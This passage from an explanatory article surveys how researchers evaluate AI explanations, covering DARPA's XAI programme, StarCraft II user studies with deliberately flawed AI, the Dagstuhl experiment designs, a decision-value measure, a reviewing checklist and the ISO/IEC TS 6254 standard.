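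Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. In the hypothetical examples, the bank has built a new model that scores named concepts, such as "unsteady income", before it estimates the risk.

| Condition | What loan officers would see |
|---|---|
| Without explanation | The new model's estimate |
| With explanation | The estimate and all the concept scores |
| Partial explanation | The estimate and some of the scores |
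| Control | The estimate of the best available black box |

The control condition shows whether the bank gained or lost by switching models, in addition to the usual comparison with and without an explanation. This matters because the new model may be less accurate. Experiments that only add an explanation to an existing model can't measure the effect of switching.

The teams were also to use five kinds of measure.

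| Measure | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Explanation quality | Whether the explanation meets criteria chosen beforehand |
| Satisfaction | How complete, useful and accurate users think it is |
| Mental model | How well users understand the system and predict what it will do |
| Task performance | How well users do the job the system is meant to support |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to |

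A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, connected these measures in a theory that a good explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model can improve performance, and both help the user to trust the system appropriately. These links do not always hold, so researchers have to take each measure separately rather than infer it from the others. People who could predict the output of a house-price formula were worse at noticing its errors, and people judging meals caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the explanation they preferred.

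The same team was supposed to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational model and check it against the other teams' results. Such a model might have predicted which explanations would work before anyone recruited volunteers to test them.

### What the programme produced

DARPA dropped the common problems because its managers came to think they would learn more from varied approaches in many settings. The computational model proved too ambitious, and the psychologists instead produced descriptions of how explanation works.

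The Naval Research Laboratory then developed a scoring system for the teams' user studies. It covered the task, the explanations and their display, the choice of participants, the hypothesis, and the collection and analysis of data. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did the tasks on their own, many of them online.

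This gave the programme a common standard for experiments, which is useful because so many published tests are weak. But a high score meant that a team had designed its study well, and a well-designed study can still find that an explanation fails. Two sound studies also can't show which team's explanations were better if one tests a robot finding its way around a building and the other tests a program answering questions about videos. The common problems would have allowed that comparison. Results from intelligence analysts would have been of little use for predicting how loan applicants respond, but they could have shown how deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction compare on at least one task, which is still largely unknown.

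The managers concluded in 2021 that explainable AI has no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. Their example was a doctor, who would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They still considered user studies the best way to assess explanations, and thought that researchers would often need several kinds of measure at once. They also concluded that measures of effectiveness had yet to become well established and easy for developers to use, so the programme ended without the hoped-for agreement on a method.

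### Users who would not believe a correct explanation

One of the eleven teams was unusually frank about its difficulties. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes training a neural network to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game. The network dodged enemies so well that it seemed to plan its moves. The team wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have gone straight on", but its software produced no sensible explanations.

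After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect the network playing the game rather than the software explaining its moves. When they removed enemies from the game or marked parts of the board as already visited, the network's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule that anyone could explain. If the test had been whether the explanations made sense, the software would have failed because of a fault in the network. Any common test has this problem when nobody knows the correct explanation.

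In their main study, Druce and colleagues planted flaws in an AI so that there would be a correct answer. The participants, who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours, defended a base and could hand over some of their soldiers to the AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. In one version, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

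Players quickly formed wrong ideas about the AI and held on to them. Some decided after a few failures that it was "terrible" and were reluctant to use it again. Others described it as "scared of the big enemies". A few understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human player would fail that way. If the researchers had measured only satisfaction, these players' ratings would have counted against correct explanations.

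Druce and colleagues found that the explanations improved players' understanding and scores, with no significant improvement without them. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the bottom left of the map so that the AI would keep working. But this took a good deal of teaching. An experimenter led each player through the software and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on what they meant. A refused loan applicant who has already decided that the bank dislikes people who change jobs gets only a letter, without this kind of guidance.

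### Experiments that others can reuse

In spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to draft experiments that others could reuse. Their report, by Stumpf and colleagues, defines seven criteria. Two concern the explanation: faithfulness, and stability, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. The other five concern people: how well they think they understand, how well they actually understand, how much they say they trust the system, how they rely on it, and how well they perform with it. The researchers then sketched three experiments.

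| | Tumour images | Hiring | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve a model | Check whether a model is fair | Support a decision |
| Participants | Medical experts | Job applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs | Nurses |
| Task | Correct the model's labels on 20 images, about 3 of them wrong | Study the system's explanations and judge how well it does its job | Decide which of ten patients gets the only free bed |
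| Main results to record | Accuracy of people with the model, and of the model after retraining | Perceived fairness, satisfaction, understanding, trust and faithfulness | Whether nurses choose the right patient, and whether they follow the AI only when it is right |

The intensive-care design is the most detailed. Each nurse first chooses a patient without help and then sees the AI's ranking, which is right 80 per cent of the time. One group sees only the ranking. Another also sees what would have had to be different for a second patient to come first, and a third sees how much each fact counted in ranking one patient above another. Researchers in ten hospitals could follow this plan and compare their results directly. That would be an advance, because researchers have repeated very few studies of explanations, as Nava Tintarev pointed out at the seminar.

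However, the designs don't make results comparable between purposes. In intensive care, the main question is whether people perform better and rely on the AI appropriately, but Stumpf and colleagues consider performance and reliance irrelevant to checking a system for fairness. Conversely, they make it optional to test whether nurses can predict the AI. They acknowledge that researchers can rarely satisfy every criterion at once and must set priorities, but they offer no general rule for doing so when measures disagree.

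The participants disagreed even about what makes an explanation correct. In his talk, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. An excellent argument of this kind could still fail the report's criterion of faithfulness.

The hiring experiment is closest to the loan applicant's situation, and its designers suggest that counterfactuals would be especially useful to job applicants. They would recruit online volunteers to play the applicants, which would keep costs down, but they admit that hiring managers are harder to find or imitate. A volunteer who has lost nothing may also read a refusal letter less carefully than someone who needed the money.

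### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a measure that does not require a known correct explanation. They value an explanation by how much it could improve a stated decision. Researchers have to list the possible actions, identify the unknown fact that determines which action is best, and give every combination a score. The most that anyone could gain from using the information in each case is

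Δ = R_X − R_∅

where

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R_X = average over x of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] }

Here a is the action, s is the unknown fact, u is the score and E is the expected value. R_∅ is the best expected score for someone who knows only how common each outcome is. R_X is the expected score of someone who makes perfect use of x, the information about each case.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, and that a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0. An officer who approves everybody scores 0.60 on average. If perfect use of the files would give 0.85, then Δ is 0.25. Suppose also that officers who see the model's estimate score 0.80, and that nobody who saw only their decisions could do better. An explanation can then add at most 0.05. To measure what it does add, the bank would randomly show it to some officers and not to others. If those who see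 it score 0.82, its measured value is 0.02, which is small but is two fifths of the possible gain. The method can thus show whether an explanation added little because it didn't help or because little improvement was possible.

Much like Chen and colleagues, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and output. It can help real people only by drawing attention to something they would otherwise have missed or misused.

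Guo and colleagues tried out the measure by reanalysing two experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy, with the margin of error in brackets.

| Reviews | Explanation | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
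| Hotels | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Hotels | Similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Hotels | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Books | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Beers | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

The measure helps explain the difference. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews unaided, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so there was a lot of room for help. In the other experiment, most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation would have predicted this failure. That is plausible, but they did the calculation after the results were known, and for only two experiments.

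Words highlighted at random cannot show what the model relied on, yet they helped people's decisions almost as much as the words LIME highlighted, and the margins of error overlap. It is correct to count this as a benefit when measuring decisions, but such a measure cannot replace a test of whether people understand the model's criteria.

An explanation's score also depends on which decision it is meant to support. The refused applicant might be deciding what to change before applying again, and her choice would score 1 if the model would then approve her. The bank can check this against the model, and a counterfactual would probably do very well. If she is deciding whether to contest the refusal, the bank needs a different score, and the same counterfactual may be useless. People can also disagree about the scores, since a bank may fear a bad loan more than a wrongful refusal, while the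 applicant will not. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the worst case over many possible scores, which reduces the problem but still requires someone to specify the decision.

R_X is difficult to calculate for texts and images. Every review, for example, is unique, so in a simple calculation the ideal decision-maker would never make a mistake, having seen each review with its right answer. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases before calculating R_X, and their estimate of the best possible performance depends partly on the grouping.

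### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues want to change what researchers have to demonstrate before they publish. They propose that reviewers ask five questions about a paper.

1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, for whom and for what use?
2. Could an experiment prove its claims wrong?
3. Does it test whether the explanations are faithful, in a way that fits their purpose?
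4. Does it describe a concrete use, rather than a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
5. Did the researchers test the explanations with people in the intended setting?

Counterfactuals do well on the first question because they have a precise aim, which is to find the smallest change that reverses the output. LIME does less well because nobody has specified which aspect of an explanation its width setting is supposed to control, as Moshkovitz and colleagues object.

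*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on unsolved problems in the field, notes that it is often unclear when an explanation counts as incorrect, and that it is still an open question where the correct answers for benchmarks should come from. A false counterfactual is easy to refute, but it is much less clear what would refute the statement that a neuron "represents" unsteady income.

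Like the Naval Research Laboratory's scoring system, the checklist is for judging research rather than explanations. A paper could satisfy all five points and still report that its explanations were useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no paper meets every point, though they give examples of papers that meet each point individually.

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers are most likely to skip the fifth point. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by testing an automated measure against people's performance on one particular task and, if the two agree, using the measure for later work on that task. A bank, for example, could test once with real applicants whether an automated score predicts which letters help people choose a change that works. If it does, the bank could use the score to compare dozens of drafts. Such a score may not exist. When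 Colin and colleagues tested automated scores for heat maps in this way, the scores did not predict which maps helped people.

Some researchers may doubt that this is the right time to work on definitions and standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Existing methods may be too flawed to build on.** They reply that the work they have in mind is not a theory of today's methods. It would set goals and tests that future methods have to meet.
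- **New methods bring quicker benefits.** They accept this, but expect that clear principles will save more effort in the long run by keeping people out of dead ends.
- **Agreement may come by itself, as it did in deep learning, where practice ran ahead of theory.** They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether predictions were getting more accurate. Explainability has no such signal.

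Their last reply is the most convincing, because measures of explanations often contradict one another. It shows that the field needs a signal of progress, but leaves open whether one signal could serve everyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves reject a single universal benchmark, because tasks, users and criteria for success differ too much.

### A technical standard

In September 2025, two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It counts a system as explainable if a particular audience can understand why the system behaves as it does. It also lists the objectives of different groups, from developers to the people a system affects, and classifies methods that might meet them.

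TS 6254 has a section on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. Its stated scope covers descriptions of methods and guidance on where they apply, but not a common test with a pass mark that a regulator could apply to a bank's letters.

The specification's main contribution is a shared vocabulary. In a draft from March 2025, ISO/IEC defined "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's decisions, and "simulatability" as people's ability to work out the output by applying the criteria in their heads. Either could be the basis for a prediction test. The draft also distinguished a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which would be sufficient for the decision whether or not it had any effect. Both count as explanations if people can understand them. Two organisations could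 therefore use the vocabulary correctly and still disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful.

### Should anyone expect a single method?

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026) still listed the lack of scientific consensus and standard procedures among the field's main difficulties. Researchers may have been careless, or they may have been looking for a single evaluation method that can't exist.

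Nobody expects one measure to work for both painkillers and antibiotics, because they do different things. Yet medical researchers agree on much about how to test drugs, such as having a comparison group and choosing the outcome before seeing the results. Explanations also serve different purposes. A developer looking for a fault, a nurse choosing a patient and an applicant planning to reapply would each be right to ignore a result that mattered to the others. Even faithfulness may not always be necessary. Moshkovitz and colleagues think it usually is, but they allow exceptions, such as a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

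On this view, the attempts above achieved more than they seem to have. DARPA's scoring system, the Dagstuhl designs and the checklist all help researchers run better tests, even though none provides a universal measure of a good explanation.

People who are free to choose a measure may choose a flattering one. A bank could truthfully report that 90 per cent of refused applicants found its letter clear, even if the letter gave the wrong reason. To prevent this, someone other than the bank has to choose the measure, but the whole field doesn't have to agree on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union has already said that the purpose of explaining an automated decision is to allow people to contest it. A regulator could test whether refusal letters do this by giving volunteers letters based on files that contain a known error and counting how many find the error.
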